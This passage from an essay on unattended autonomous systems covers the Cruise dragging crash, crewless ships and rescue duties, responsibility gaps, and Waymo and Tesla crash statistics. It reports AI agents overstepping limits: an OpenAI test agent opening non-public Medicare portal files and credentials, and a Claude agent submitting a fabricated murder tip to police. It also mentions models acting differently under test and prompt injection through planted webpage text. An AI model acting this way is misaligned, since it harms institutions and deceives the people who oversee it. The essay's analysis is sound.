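The remote staff connected too late to intervene. One of them later described seeing the woman flung onto the hood and hearing the bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. They could perceive the accident and may have understood it, but the car moved without waiting for their advice. Cruise could easily have made it wait. Koopman suggests that the company probably did not because its cars had drawn heavy criticism for stopping in the street and blocking traffic.

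Emergency dispatchers learned of the crash at 9:31 p.m., about two minutes after it happened. Koopman attributes the call to a bystander and finds no sign that Cruise or its contractors ever contacted the emergency services, although the remote staff evidently knew the car had hit someone. When rescuers arrived at 9:37, they used the car's communication link to ask the staff to keep it still.

A conscientious driver would probably have got out, seen the woman under the car and called for help at once. In central San Francisco, this might have saved a minute or so. On an empty road at night, with no bystander to call for help, she could have lain there until a remote worker acted or another car came past.

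The Nissan's driver was nearer than anyone at Cruise and almost certainly knew what had happened, but fled. The driver met every condition for effective presence except the will to help.

Cruise also took longer to learn what its car had done because no driver was there to report it that night. More than six hours passed before an engineer told colleagues, at 3:45 a.m., that the car had moved with the woman underneath. The lack of a driver only partly explains the delay, since contractors at the scene had seen the blood on the road and remote staff had watched the car pull over. Cruise had the information and failed to pass it on. Its first report to the federal road safety regulator left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company admitted filing a false record and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence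 A Federal Investigation*).

### What a delay costs

A simple model shows how slow intervention can cancel out the benefit of a more reliable machine. All the numbers in it are illustrative. The expected harm from a machine is the rate of its faults multiplied by the average harm per fault:

*H = r × h(d)*

Here *r* is the number of faults per million hours of running, *d* is the delay before somebody intervenes, and *h(d)* is the average harm per fault, which grows with the delay.

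Suppose an attended machine has 10 faults per million hours, and each does 1 unit of harm on average because an operator can step in. Its expected harm is 10 units per million hours. If each fault in an unattended machine does 4 units of harm on average, that machine can have at most 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 faults per million hours without doing more harm overall, so it has to be four times as reliable.

The factor of four depends on how good the operator is. It arises, for example, if every fault would do 4 units of harm if left alone and the operator stops three out of four before they do any. The attended machine then averages 1 unit of harm per fault. If the operator stops only half, the average is 2 units, and the unattended machine can have 5 faults per million hours without doing more harm than the attended one. If the operator is asleep, it can have 10, as many as the attended machine. For a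 fair comparison, the attended machine's 10 faults should also include the operator's own mistakes, such as pressing the wrong pedal.

A deployer can also reduce the harm per fault. If an automatic stop and a crash alarm cut the unattended machine's average from 4 units to 2, it too can be allowed 5 faults per million hours instead of 2.5. This may be much cheaper than eliminating half the faults. A rule that a Cruise car must stay put after hitting anything until a person has looked at the camera images would have prevented the dragging, though it would not have prevented any collisions.

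In practice, harm seldom grows smoothly with delay. For Williams, all of it happened at once. In Yokohama, nearly all of it happened at the eighth second, so anyone who arrived later could only treat injuries. In San Francisco, it came in stages, first from the Nissan, then from the Cruise car's impact and then from the dragging, and it would have kept growing if the ambulance had been late. A deployer using the model should therefore estimate the effect of delay separately for each kind of fault.

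Very different accidents can also produce equal totals. Ten bruised hands may add up to the same number of units as two or three crushed ones, but most people would rather face the higher chance of a bruise. People usually compare driverless cars with human drivers by counting crashes, which measures only *r*. A fleet with fewer crashes could still do more harm if its cars handled the aftermath badly enough.

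### Rescue at sea without a crew

People in danger at sea often depend on ships that had nothing to do with their trouble. Far from land, the nearest help may be a passing container ship.

The law of the sea therefore requires captains to help. Under article 98 of the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, states must require the captain of any ship that flies their flag to assist anyone found at sea in danger of being lost. The captain must also go as fast as possible to people in distress after learning that they need help, if this can reasonably be expected. Captains need not put the ship, its crew or its passengers in serious danger. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, the main treaty on ship safety, places a similar duty directly on captains, who must record the reason in the ship's log if the ship does not go.

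A crewless ship has no crew to endanger, which removes one of the usual reasons for staying away from an emergency. It could relay a distress call to the coastguard and steer towards its source. Once there, it could light up the water, drop an inflatable raft, shelter a small boat from the wind, and keep its cameras on the survivors so that a helicopter can find them.

Getting people out of the water is much harder. Someone who still has the strength might climb a ladder or net, if the ship can lower one. On an ordinary ship, sailors would launch a boat or hoist aboard anyone who couldn't climb, such as an unconscious person or a small child. Survivors who got aboard a crewless ship would have nobody to treat them for cold or injuries. They might not have drinking water or a heated cabin either, because a ship designed to sail without people has no other need for these.

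Remote control solves only part of this problem. A captain on shore with good cameras and a fast connection may be able to avoid a collision about as well as one on board, yet have no way to lift a swimmer out of the sea. Similarly, a remote driver whose lorry comes across a crash on a lonely road may be unable to physically help the victims.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, has been developing a code for maritime autonomous surface ships. In 2023 its working group on legal questions agreed that every such ship should have a human master, however automated it is. The master need not be aboard but should be able to intervene when necessary. This means a person can still hold the duty of rescue. But a master on shore can do only what the ship's equipment allows, so how much the duty helps depends on whether the owner has fitted ladders,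 rafts and cameras.

Under a timetable revised in 2025, the IMO planned to adopt a voluntary code in May 2026. It is due to adopt a binding code by July 2030, which would take effect in January 2032. A voluntary code cannot cancel states' treaty duties, so in the meantime the duty of rescue applies to crewless ships as far as possible, although its drafters assumed that ships would have people aboard.

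Crewless ships could make the sea more dangerous for other people without ever having an accident. Suppose ten ships are in the region when a yacht sinks, and each has a 20% chance of being close enough to save the crew. The chance that at least one can save them is about 89%. If five of the ten are crewless and cannot take anyone aboard, it falls to about 67%. The model of expected harm would not count this loss, because none of the five has had a fault.

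A ship with no crew also has no sailors who might need rescuing. On a route that carries almost nothing but cargo ships, this benefit could well outweigh the loss of potential rescuers. It would do little for people in yachts, fishing boats and overloaded migrant boats, who would have fewer crewed ships around them. One remedy would be to make the owners of crewless ships pay for rescue vessels or aircraft on the routes they use, to replace the protection that their sailors used to provide at no extra charge.

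## Wrongdoing while nobody is watching, and who answers for it

Wrongdoing can be much harder to notice than an accident like the one on the Yokohama train, whose passengers knew at once that something had gone wrong. If software opens a government agency's private files at night, nothing breaks and nobody gets hurt, so the agency may learn of it only months later, from the company that ran the software.

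An operator's absence can lead to wrongdoing in three ways:

- a system does something that would be wrong if a person did it, such as opening private files;
- a deployer leaves a system unattended so as not to know what it does, or not to have to decide;
- a third party takes advantage of the missing attendant, for example by wrecking an empty taxi.

Vandals and deployers who deliberately ignore problems are people, so we can blame them in the ordinary way. It is less clear who has done wrong when a system does something that nobody wanted or told it to do. Two AI companies disclosed such cases in the autumn of 2026.

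### Private files on a health portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental AI model that it did not intend to release. The model ran without the full set of safeguards used in OpenAI's public products. One of its tasks was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, Australia.

The model was supposed to find the answer in published statistics. It had difficulty doing so, and while searching, it opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to OpenAI's statement, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files. OpenAI had not authorised any of this.

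Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from nearly 100 pages of messages that a minister released to parliament.

| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 a.m. (18 June in California) | The agent opens the files |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing old runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public |
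| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email, about 35 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the problem and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |

OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to discover what its agent had done and at least another 29 to tell the agency. The portal stayed online for 88 days after the intrusion. OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Checking was reasonable, but OpenAI could have sent its description of the problem much earlier and noted that the checks were unfinished. With that description to work from, Services Australia confirmed the problem within four days of reading the email, including a weekend.

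Effectively nobody was watching either the agent or the system it entered. The agency had not noticed the intrusion itself. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would also examine why government systems had missed it.

No patient is known to have lost any privacy. OpenAI found no evidence that its model had reached medical records, and the portal held statistics rather than personal files. The incident burdened the agency, whose staff spent days investigating, and anyone who needed the portal while it was offline. OpenAI's models had also been active on the websites of three other Australian public bodies, where the company says they did not reach individuals' records. The main wrong resembles trespass, in which an intruder who walks through somebody's house wrongs the owner even if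 he takes nothing.

The victims depended heavily on OpenAI to learn what had happened, and its account changed. The email of 10 September reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and a briefing for the responsible minister repeated this eight days later. The company later said that the model had retrieved credentials, among other things. Services Australia could check its own logs, but a victim with poor records would have had little to rely on except the deployer's account.

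### A false tip to the police

At 11:27 p.m. on Saturday 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. The model wrote as somebody who recalled seeing a person "matching the description" near the street named on the page, but the sighting was made up.

The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". Its instructions prohibited logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and sending anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. The message reads more like a sample answer than an attempt to mislead detectives, but the model sent it through a real website.

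Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and stopped the automated testing. It told the police nine days later, on 7 October. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that the police had not known about the tip until then. Their system had marked the message as spam, so no investigator ever saw it.

Officials did not explain why the message went to spam, so it is unclear whether the filter would catch the next one. If this tip had reached detectives, they might have wasted time on it, and they might have suspected an innocent person who fitted the description.

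The tip was one of several incidents Anthropic disclosed on 9 October. The company's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also covers agents that accessed paywalled data, and concludes that the cases found so far had "minimal real-world impact". According to a BBC report relayed in *Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (2026), the US State Department said an Anthropic agent had filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed.

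The Philadelphia police were harsher, calling the delay "unacceptable" and pointing out that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators working to secure answers". The two assessments are compatible, because a lie to the police is wrong even if they ignore it. Anthropic was describing how much harm its agents had done, while the police objected to a false statement about a murder and to hearing about it so late.

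Anyone watching the screen that Saturday night could have recognised and stopped an invented witness statement, even without technical training. Supervising the Medicare search would have been harder, because it required understanding the agent's commands. But neither company could realistically have assigned a person to watch every agent. OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and checking just one billion of them at one second each would take a person almost 32 years without a break.

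Both companies have since limited what such agents can reach. OpenAI blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned and supplies stored copies of webpages instead, so an agent there cannot send anything to the police through their website, even when nobody is watching. Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

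### The ring of Gyges

People have long wondered how far good conduct depends on being watched. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells the story of a shepherd, an ancestor of Gyges of Lydia, who finds a gold ring that makes him invisible when he turns it inwards. He uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon argues that a just man with such a ring would act no differently from an unjust one, because people behave justly only when they might otherwise suffer for it. Socrates replies that injustice ruins the wrongdoer's own soul, so a wise person would be just even with the ring.

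Experiments support Glaucon only partly. In a common design, volunteers roll a die in private and report the number, and higher numbers generally earn more money. Researchers cannot check any single roll, but they can compare the average report with the average expected if everyone were honest. *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies of this type and found that people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. The sums were small, however, whereas the man in Glaucon's story stood to gain a throne.

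A simple machine such as a spring gun works the same way whether or not anyone is watching, although an observer might be able to prevent harm. Some AI models behave differently when they appear to be under test, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave unattended.

The ring is a better comparison for the deployer's position. Somebody who leaves a dishonest job to a machine does not have to watch it happen, and may not even have to ask for the dishonesty. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the die-rolling task. About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75% of those who had to write explicit rules for a machine that reported for them. Of those who only had to set the machine a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and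 profit, 12% to 16% were honest.

People who deploy a machine can use it to avoid making a decision themselves. If the machine lies to reach a goal they set, they could tell themselves that they never asked it to lie. A landlord who would be ashamed to turn away a family with a disabled child might still tell a program to choose the most profitable tenants and never look at whom it rejects.

People also avoid information that would oblige them to behave better. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Dana, Weber and Kuang asked volunteers to choose between $6 and $5 for themselves. When volunteers knew that taking $6 would leave somebody else with $1 instead of $5, about three-quarters took the $5. Other volunteers did not know how their choice would affect the other person but could find out for free by clicking a button, and 44% of them did not click it.

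The law calls some of this behaviour *wilful blindness*. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a case about a copied deep fryer, the US Supreme Court set two conditions for it. The person must believe that a fact very probably exists, and must take deliberate action to avoid learning it. A court can then treat the person much as if they had known.

The second condition is difficult to apply to unattended machines. A shop manager who suspects an employee of cheating customers has to make some effort not to notice, such as leaving the room whenever the employee serves someone, whereas the deployer of an autonomous system can stay ignorant by doing nothing. Switching off a machine's records would be a deliberate step, but never reading them might not be. A moral standard can be stricter than the legal one, so that a deployer is at fault for skipping an easy check that was likely to reveal something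 unwelcome.

By that standard, neither AI company looks wilfully blind, because both found the incidents in their own records and reported them. But they took longer to do so than the people affected had a right to expect.

### When outsiders take advantage

In *Social Change and Crime Rate Trends* (1979), the sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson argued that a theft or assault happens when a motivated offender meets a suitable target and no *capable guardian* is present. A guardian is anyone whose presence would discourage the crime, and is more often a neighbour or a shop assistant than a police officer.

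On this account, crime can rise even if the number of people inclined to commit it stays the same. Cohen and Felson used it to explain why burglary in the United States rose steeply during the 1960s and early 1970s, even though poverty had fallen. More married women had jobs and more people lived alone, so more homes stood empty during the day. Televisions had also become light enough to carry away. The share of burglaries committed in homes during the day about doubled over roughly the same period.

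Public transport gives a closer comparison with unattended machines, because companies removed staff from vehicles long before vehicles could drive themselves. Sturman examined damage to double-decker buses in Manchester for the Home Office report *Crime as Opportunity* (1976). The upper deck had the most damage, especially the back seats, where the driver could see least. Buses with only a driver had more damage than buses that also had a conductor.

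Dutch cities took conductors off their trams in the 1960s, then in the 1980s hired more than a thousand people to check tickets and give passengers information on trams, buses and metro trains. Van Andel (1989), in *Crime Prevention that Works*, found that fare-dodging fell sharply, though the effect on violence and vandalism was less clear. The Dutch result is probably more persuasive than the Manchester one for the point about guardians, because it shows what happened when staff came back. In Manchester, buses with and without conductors may also have run on different routes.

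There are not yet good statistics on wrongdoing involving driverless taxis, but there have been striking incidents. In February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed the windows of an empty taxi run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, and set it on fire. Later that year two men in the same city stood in front of a Waymo taxi and pestered the woman inside for her phone number. The car stayed still, as it should when someone is standing in front of it, and the passenger had no way to drive it away. A human driver might have reversed or told the men to move.

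A taxi driver can deter crime but can also be a victim of it. Taxi drivers in the United States have long had one of the highest murder rates of any occupation, largely because they carry cash and work alone with strangers. A driverless taxi has no driver to attack, and the cameras on all sides of it may help the police investigate a crime even if they don't prevent it. Judging whether passengers and property are safer overall would require figures for taxis with and without drivers on comparable streets at comparable hours, not just a count of burnt-out taxis.

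Guardians can discourage crime without meeting the five conditions for effective presence. A bus conductor who would be too frightened to confront a vandal may still deter one, because the vandal doesn't know that. A nominal supervisor therefore has some value that could not be seen in the Tempe crash. Even a distracted person behind the wheel, who is almost useless for protecting a pedestrian on a dark road, may be quite useful for deterring someone from slashing the seats.

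Outsiders can also exploit software agents. An agent that reads webpages for its user may come across text that a stranger has planted to look like an instruction. If the agent follows it, the stranger is using the user's access for his own purpose. The user might notice that a search for flights has turned into something else if they are following the work, but not if they are asleep.

Later work in criminology added two more kinds of protector. Felson described *handlers*, such as parents, who restrain a possible offender. John Eck added *place managers*, such as landlords and shopkeepers, who look after a location. During the Medicare incident, OpenAI was in the position of a handler but was not watching its agent, and Services Australia managed the portal but did not notice the intrusion. No handler was watching in Philadelphia either, but a spam filter did the place manager's job.

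### Looking for somebody who did wrong

Criminal law has trouble with acts that a system performs by itself. In Pennsylvania, it is a misdemeanour to pretend to give the police information about an offence while knowing that one has none. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) points out that the offence applies to "a person". The law does not treat Claude as one, and apparently nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip when the model sent it. The police may therefore have received a false report without anyone having committed the offence. ITPro reports that the Australian government set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether the intrusion was a criminal offence.

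The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that the difficulty goes deeper than the wording of statutes. He started from the traditional condition that people are responsible only for what they had control over, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to act on them. Ordinary machines cause no special trouble for this condition. If a blade flies off a saw because it was badly made, the manufacturer is responsible, and if it flies off because the user ignored the manual, the user is.

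A learning machine is different because experience changes the rules by which it acts. Its makers do not write those rules, and may be unable to read them. Matthias's argument runs as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for a machine's act only if they could predict and control it well enough.
2. When a machine learns as it operates, its makers and users cannot always do so, even in principle.
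3. So there are acts of such machines for which nobody can fairly be responsible.

Matthias thought society could either give up learning machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that its traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an AI-directed aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. The system has identified the soldiers correctly, and it bombs them because it has calculated some military advantage in killing them.

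Sparrow considers whom to hold responsible. The programmers may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, and they do not control what it learns. The commanding officer sent the aircraft but did not choose this target. Blaming the machine makes sense only if we can punish it, and we cannot punish something that cannot suffer. Sparrow believes war can be just only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths, so he concludes it is wrong to use such weapons. He compares them to child soldiers, whom commanders cannot fully control and who are not fully responsible for their actions.

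### Replies to the responsibility gap

Many critics trace responsibility to the people who deploy the system. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does unwarranted harm. A commander who decides whether, where and when to launch the weapon has a good deal of control, even without choosing each target.

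The critics can add that we seldom require anyone to foresee a particular event in detail. In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh went for a tea break and left an open manhole under a canvas tent with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in to explore. A lamp fell down the hole and caused an explosion, which badly burned one of them. The House of Lords held that it was enough for liability that the kind of harm was foreseeable. Burns from a paraffin lamp were an obvious danger, even though nobody could reasonably have expected an explosion.

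The false tip looks fairly easy to trace in this way. An agent that invents tasks on randomly chosen webpages will eventually reach a page with a form. Anthropic's instructions already prohibited several ways of affecting real websites, so somebody had thought of the general danger. People could have foreseen that the agent might send false information to a real organisation without predicting that it would do so on a murder website.

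OpenAI's case is less straightforward. It searched its older records and found the Medicare intrusion only after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in July. In June it had less warning of what its agents might do. But it had chosen to connect a model to the live internet without its usual safeguards, and having those safeguards suggests that it knew models could misbehave.

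This reply has a limit. If we describe the foreseeable kind of harm loosely enough, for example as "the system may do something bad", deployers become responsible for everything their systems do. That might be a sensible rule for compensation, since the deployer profits from the system and can buy insurance, but it is a poor rule for blame because it treats careful and reckless deployers alike.

Simpson and Müller (2016) offer a different answer in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, comparing autonomous weapons to bridges. No engineer can build a bridge that will never fall, so society sets a tolerable level of risk and requires engineers to meet it. If a bridge collapses, the builder is responsible if they used cheap steel, and the authorities are responsible if they set the standard carelessly. If the standard was reasonable and the builder met it, the collapse may be nobody's fault. On this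 view, a harm that nobody is responsible for is not necessarily a moral failure, because people accepted a small risk for good reasons and distributed it fairly.

A tolerated level of risk is easier to accept for accidents than for wrongdoing. Most people can accept a rule that allows a tiny rate of brake failures, but a rule that allows one false witness statement per million hours sounds much stranger. For a human witness, such a quota would amount to permission to lie. But no person made up the tip in Philadelphia, and from the deployer's side it was closer to a manufacturing defect. It therefore seems reasonable to tolerate such defects up to a limit, provided that the limit is low and somebody checks for breaches. The people affected can fairly object that they never agreed to bear the risk. Philadelphia's police, for example, had no say in whether an experimental process should visit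 their website.

Compensation and insurance still leave some people dissatisfied. *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (Danaher, 2016) uses the term *retribution gap* for cases in which people want to punish somebody but nobody is suitable to punish. A company can pay for an injury even if none of its employees deserves to go to prison. Punishing a nominal supervisor who could not have stopped the machine is a bad way to satisfy the wish for punishment, because it moves the blame to someone who had even less control than the deployer.

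### Responsibility without prevention

The main argument does not depend on a responsibility gap. Even if Matthias and Sparrow are wrong, and somebody is fully responsible for everything an autonomous system does, an unattended system still has nobody there to prevent harm. The owner of a spring gun, for example, is clearly responsible because he meant it to shoot an intruder, and the jury that convicted Ceballos needed no new theory of responsibility. Even so, nobody could have stopped the shot when the boy opened the garage door.

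The reverse can also happen. An alert operator at a chemical plant might hear two alarms at once and reasonably deal with the one that looks worse, while the other fault injures a colleague. She could have prevented the injury, but her choice was sensible. If the plant's designers and managers also did their jobs properly, nobody may deserve blame.

The Medicare intrusion is closer to the spring gun than to the chemical plant, although nobody at OpenAI wanted it to happen. No one was in a position to interrupt the agent in June. Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October 2026. Australia had an identifiable company to question, and it had already apologised.

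The two problems need different remedies. A law that makes deployers pay for whatever their systems do can close a responsibility gap almost completely, but it doesn't help a person lying under a car. A guard with a stop button can prevent harm even if the law never holds the guard liable.

Liability can encourage prevention, since a company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to avoid them. That reason is weaker when injuries are less likely to be discovered. If an unattended wrong costs a company $1 million when it comes to light, but only one in ten does, the company expects to pay $100,000 for each and may decide against spending $200,000 to prevent each one. When the deployer's own records are the main evidence, as they were in Philadelphia, the company that would have to pay also has the most control over whether anyone discovers the wrong.

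## Whether machines without an operator do more harm overall

Operators cause harm as well as prevent it. In San Francisco, a human driver knocked the woman into the path of the Cruise car and then fled. Others drive drunk, send texts or fall asleep at the wheel. If autonomous systems injure fewer people than these drivers do, it may seem perverse to call the driver's absence a moral risk. According to this objection to the fifth step of the main argument, there will be fewer accidents overall, even though nobody may be there to stop a particular one.

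Driverless taxis are the best test of the objection. They do the same job as human drivers on the same streets, and a crash is much harder to overlook than an invented police tip.

### How Waymo's taxis compare with human drivers

Waymo's driverless taxis had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. This figure comes from *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American car insurers fund. Some news reports, including Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, put the figure at roughly 65%.

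During those years, companies had to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, about incidents as minor as a scraped undercarriage, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. To make the two sets of crashes comparable, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the companies' accounts and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. About 22% of the 736 crashes they examined qualified. Waymo had 89 of the qualifying crashes, 64 of them with no driver.

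Over about 50 million driverless miles, 64 crashes make 1.28 per million miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the human rate as 4.06.

Waymo also publishes its own comparison, which focuses on injuries. In June, Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries over more than 220 million miles. By September, it had extended the analysis to 270 million miles, and the figure had risen to 95%.

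| | IIHS | Waymo, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Driverless miles** | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 | More than 270 million, up to June 2026 |
| **Places** | San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin | The same four areas and Atlanta |
| **Comparison group** | Human drivers in the same places and years, over about 222 billion miles | Estimated crash rates for human drivers in the same areas |
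| **Crashes counted** | Those a reasonable person would report to the police | Those causing injury, whoever was at fault |
| **Main results** | 68% fewer crashes, 81% fewer injury crashes | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer causing serious injury or death |
| **Who paid** | Car insurers, through IIHS | Waymo |

Waymo has an interest in a good result, but IIHS used a different method and reached almost the same figure for injury crashes. Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's research has been peer-reviewed and includes work with the reinsurer Swiss Re.

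Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) calls the IIHS study independent, which is true of the analysis but only partly true of the data, because Waymo supplied both the mileage and the crash reports. Even so, a modest error in the data could not explain Waymo's lower crash rate. For 64 crashes to match the human rate, Waymo's cars must have driven about 16 million miles instead of 50 million. Alternatively, Waymo must have hidden more than two-thirds of its crashes from a regulator, which would be risky, since Cruise was fined for hiding the details of one crash.

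The percentages for serious injuries are based on few crashes. According to *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026), the June figure reflects a difference of 45 crashes, which implies roughly 48 expected crashes and three actual ones. Three more crashes would have lowered the reduction from 94% to about 88%. Deaths are even rarer. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that driverless cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more often than average American drivers. Waymo's cars have only recently driven about that far, so it is too early for a firm conclusion about deaths alone.

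Waymo's advantage also depends on which drivers and roads it is compared with. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) points out that the human average includes impaired drivers, and that Waymo's cars drove on slower roads and kept off highways. An alert, sober driver would be harder to beat than the average one. The effect of the roads is unclear, because highways generally have fewer crashes per mile than city streets but more severe ones.

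The results also vary by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample there was small.

None of these doubts is large enough to cancel the overall difference. On the streets where they operated, Waymo's taxis very probably injured fewer people than human drivers would have over the same distance. This is the right sort of evidence for a deployer to offer under the fifth step. A company without such evidence can't rely on Waymo's, because Teoh and colleagues state that their results apply only to the vehicles they studied.

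### Why eight Cybercab crashes do not give a crash rate

Tesla's Cybercab is a purpose-built driverless taxi. About two months after public rides began in Austin, Loynds (2026) reported in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that Cybercabs had been in eight crashes. The details in the table come from AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*.

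| Use of the car | Place | Speed beforehand | What happened | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi service, with a safety monitor aboard | Austin car park | 5 mph | It drove into a water-filled pothole | None |
| Taxi service | Austin car park exit | Stopped | Another vehicle backed into it | None |
| Taxi service | Austin, in traffic | Stopped | A pickup truck hit it from behind | None |
| Taxi service | Austin car park | Up to 3 mph | It drove over a concrete edge, across a pavement and off a kerb | None |
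| Test with a driver | Philadelphia highway | 53 mph | Collision with a car | Unknown |
| Test with a driver | Austin highway | 5 mph | Collision with an SUV | Minor, needing hospital treatment |
| Test with a driver | Intersection in Lehi, Utah | 11 mph | Collision with an SUV | Minor |
| Test with a driver | Tampa highway | Stopped | Collision with a car | None |

These crashes don't show whether having a driver aboard makes the car safer or more dangerous. The driverless taxis and the test cars with drivers had four crashes each, and both confirmed injuries happened with a driver aboard. But the taxis kept to slow streets and car parks in one city, while the test cars also drove on highways in several states. Tesla also withheld its written accounts of the four test crashes as confidential, so, as UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* notes, outsiders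 cannot tell who was at fault.

The distances driven are also missing. Tesla reported no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October, but that total excludes miles driven with a safety monitor or in test cars. One of the four taxi crashes and all four test crashes therefore happened in miles it does not count. *Opt incidente cu Tesla Cybercab apar în datele americane*, from the Romanian technology site Playtech, explains that a serious comparison would need distances driven in similar conditions, the mix of roads and the severity of each crash.

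Comparing crashes per mile is useful only if both counts include the same kinds of crash. Fortune (2026) reported 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles for Tesla's earlier taxis in Austin, or about one every 57,000 miles, compared with one every 500,000 for the average American driver. Tesla's taxis may well have been worse than human drivers, but companies report bumps at walking pace that most motorists would not report.

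Waymo's cars would also look bad on a raw count of reported crashes. Jacobs, in *Tesla's Robotaxis are already crashing in Austin*, gives 1,267 crashes over about 125 million miles, or one every 98,600 miles. The IIHS figures, from which researchers removed duplicates, supervised driving and trivial scrapes, work out at one every 780,000 miles for Waymo and one every 246,000 for human drivers. Waymo's crash rate therefore seems to be two and a half times the human rate on the raw count, but about a third of it on the IIHS figures.

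Small samples can also mislead in a company's favour. Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* reports that in July 2026 Tesla claimed its taxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles without a "notable" incident. At the rate in the IIHS study, human drivers would have about 1.5 police-reported crashes over that distance. A fleet with the same crash rate would have about a one-in-five chance of having none.

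### Failures that affect a whole fleet

Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), wants people to judge driverless cars by data from millions of miles rather than by one viral video. GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* also quotes his complaint that people expect these cars to be flawless while accepting human drivers' deadly record. He is right about ordinary crashes, but one strange incident can sometimes reveal more than an average, because every car in a fleet may share the fault that caused it.

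Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a one-in-1,000 chance of a dangerous failure in any year. If the cars fail independently, there will be about one failure a year, and the chance of ten or more in the same year is less than one in a million. If the cars share a fault that makes them all fail together, the average is still one failure a year, but all 1,000 cars fail in about one year in 1,000 and none fail in the others. A review of the first five years would almost certainly find no failures.

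Many driverless cars can fail at once, whereas human drivers rarely all make the same mistake at the same time. In Wuhan, China, a malfunction stopped at least 100 driverless taxis in the middle of the road, and Engadget reports similar blockages in several American cities, some of them after power cuts. Drivers on board could probably have moved many of the cars out of the way. Even if a stoppage injures no one directly, the blocked street can delay an ambulance.

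Shared software also has a large advantage, because one correction can reach every car. Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, recalled more than a hundred vehicles in July 2026 because they failed to recognise smoke, and Waymo recalled its fleet after several taxis drove into flooded streets. When a motorist learns not to drive into floodwater, hardly any other drivers learn from it. For some faults, then, a fleet may do more harm than human drivers at first and much less afterwards.

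A deployer therefore needs more than a good average. It should also know what its cars will do if something they all rely on fails, such as a map, a phone network or the city's power supply. Ordinary driving provides little evidence about this, however many miles the cars cover.

### Who gains and who is still at risk

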